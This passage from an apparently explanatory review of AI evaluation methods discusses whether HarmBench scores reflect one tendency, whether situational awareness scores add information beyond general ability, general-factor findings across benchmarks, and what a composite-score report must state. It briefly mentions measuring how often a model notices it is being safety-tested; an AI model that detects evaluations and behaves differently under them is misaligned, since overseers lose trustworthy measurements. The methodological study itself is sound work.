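| One for each kind of item | 77% | 76% |

A single ability isn't enough to explain results across the whole benchmark, mostly because of the copyright items. Without them, separating direct requests from scenarios improves predictions by only about one percentage point, and ability on these two kinds of item has a correlation of 0.785. Ability on copyright items has correlations of only 0.451 and 0.603 with ability on the other two. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. There is therefore a strong case for scoring copyright separately, but a much weaker one for splitting direct requests from scenarios.

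The researchers then compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. If one ability explains the scores, two models with equal ability should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. Thirteen items failed this check when the researchers matched models on the single score, but only one failed when they matched them separately for each kind of item. Part of the apparent difference between the developers may therefore come from combining different kinds of items in one score, though with only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, the researchers can't rule out real differences. Two language models graded the answers, and the researchers counted anything below a perfect grade as a failure, so a different scoring method might change the results.

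The result is evidence against reading HarmBench's score as a measure of the strength of one tendency. Stewart and colleagues accept that a composite of several behaviours can still rank models on overall safety, but it can't show which model is safer in a particular respect.

### Do awareness scores add anything to general ability?

Li and colleagues argue that awareness is distinct from general ability, relying on a 24.2-point gap they report between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, whose Chatbot Arena ratings are almost identical. In the appendix, the two models score 61.2 and 44.2 on the full benchmark, a gap of 17.0, and 63.2 and 48.4 on the questions that people also answered, a gap of 14.8. The 24.2-point figure is therefore probably a mistake.

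A 17-point gap would still be large, but this is one pair out of 153, and the researchers highlighted it because it was extreme. Votes on Chatbot Arena depend on style as well as ability, so two models could please voters equally while one reasoned much better.

A better test is whether awareness scores predict something that general ability doesn't, such as how often a model notices a safety test. If a is the awareness score, b is the rate of noticing tests and c is general ability, the correlation between a and b that remains after allowing for c is:

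- (r_ab − r_ac × r_bc) / √((1 − r_ac²) × (1 − r_bc²))

Suppose awareness scores have a correlation of 0.6 with scores on noticing tests. If general ability has correlations of 0.8 with awareness and 0.7 with noticing, the correlation left after controlling for general ability is only 0.04 / 0.43, or 0.09. An evaluator could then have used almost any capability benchmark instead. Li and colleagues don't report such an analysis, and with 18 related models it would be imprecise. We don't yet know whether awareness scores add any information beyond general ability.

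### Is there one general ability?

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated because a single ability, the *general factor*, affects them all. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one dimension typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores.

Benchmarks for language models often show an even stronger pattern. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a figure of about 66% for 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and Krakauer's own figure is 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. According to *AI Cartography* (2026), many leaderboards rest on the naive assumption that every benchmark measures its own unrelated ability. Judging by these figures, that assumption is wrong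 for capability benchmarks.

Some evidence supports more than one dimension of ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study of 29 models that found separate but moderately correlated abilities in comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. It also reports that Ilić and Gignac needed a second factor, for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

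Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. But the 64% comes from only four models. With so few models, four unrelated benchmarks would produce a share of about 60% on average, so the figure is almost no evidence of whether the factor has weakened. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

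High correlations between benchmarks can also be misleading. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across a sample that spans several years. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with release date, they will have a correlation of 0.81 with each other even if their scores are unrelated among models released in the same month. Krakauer also mentions that models share much of their training data and that developers target known benchmarks.

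A general factor does not have to be a single ability. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern from any cause behind it, and Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) list other ways tests can be related, such as drawing on overlapping processes or influencing one another directly. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills of equal importance, and two tests each draw on 60 of them, with 36 in common. The tests will have a correlation of 36/60, or 0.6, even though there is no general ability.

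The newest data, from Desai and colleagues, fit a strong common dimension for capabilities but not for safety behaviours. A single number therefore summarises fairly well how models differ on ordinary capability tests. It would be a mistake to extend this conclusion to situational awareness, which depends partly on knowledge that developers may deliberately add or remove, or to long-term memory, which depends on software outside the model.

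### Do human ability structures carry over?

The best argument for testing AI systems with human test batteries is that psychologists have spent a century finding out what such tests leave out. A list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is less likely to omit memory than a list an AI company draws up from the benchmarks it already has. Human batteries also allow comparisons with people. And since language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, some of the abilities that correlate in people may well correlate in models too.

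The main objection is that the theory describes differences between people. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* explains that the theory rests on a reflective model of those differences, and argues that researchers should test assumptions about processes within individuals. Even in humans, a pattern found across people may not hold within one person. Good typists tend to be both faster and more accurate than bad ones, but any one typist who speeds up will make more mistakes.

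AI systems also don't vary in the same ways people do. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for memory storage, and a score that is the same for every system can't correlate with anything. In people, poor working memory limits reasoning, and scores on digit-repetition tests vary. But every model that Wang and colleagues tested could repeat twenty digits, so such a test can't show which of those models reasons best.

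Items can also group together for reasons that no human theory would suggest. Jiang and colleagues analysed a set of simple deduction puzzles about which animal someone fears. The items fell into three groups that had little to do with deduction. One group contained all 240 items with the answer "sheep", and another contained 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf". Models apparently differed in which animals they tended to name. A researcher who expected three kinds of deduction might well have misread the groups as those three kinds.

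Human theories can therefore suggest candidate components, but they are a poor guide to how those components relate in machines. Evaluators can investigate those relations more directly than psychologists can. Stewart and colleagues cite the view that a test is valid only if the construct it measures exists and changes in that construct cause changes in the scores. Psychologists can't reduce a volunteer's memory and then restore it, but an evaluator can limit an assistant's notes file to ten entries. If the assistant's scores for recalling facts, recalling events and updating stored information all fall, those abilities probably depend on a common store. If only the score for events falls, a single memory score is harder to justify. This experiment can be run on one system, so it doesn't require a large sample of unrelated models, which may not exist.

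### What a report must state

A reader needs seven things to interpret a composite score. The next table gives them for a hypothetical assistant.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | keeping information from the assistant's own sessions and using it in later ones; the components are parts of this, so they need not correlate |
| Components | facts, events and updating, with 100 items each and a week's delay |
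| Combination rule | all three required, fixed before testing |
| Pass marks | 70 on each, based on how many mistakes the intended users said they would accept |
| Profile | facts 92, events 81, updating 52 |
| Uncertainty | margins of about 5, 8 and 10 points; agreement between two graders of 0.85 after correction for chance |
| System tested | the exact model version, with saved notes on and web search off |

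The verdict is that the assistant doesn't meet the standard because it fails on updating. With the profile, users who only need it to remember facts can see that it might suit them, and those who distrust the pass marks can apply their own.

Evaluators often don't report how reliable their grading is. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. He chose the papers to cover particular kinds of problems, so the proportion in the whole literature may differ.

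If the evaluator also publishes the result of every item, as Jiang and colleagues recommend, others can check, for example, whether the assistant's 48 mistakes on updating were spread over many topics or nearly all concerned changes of address.
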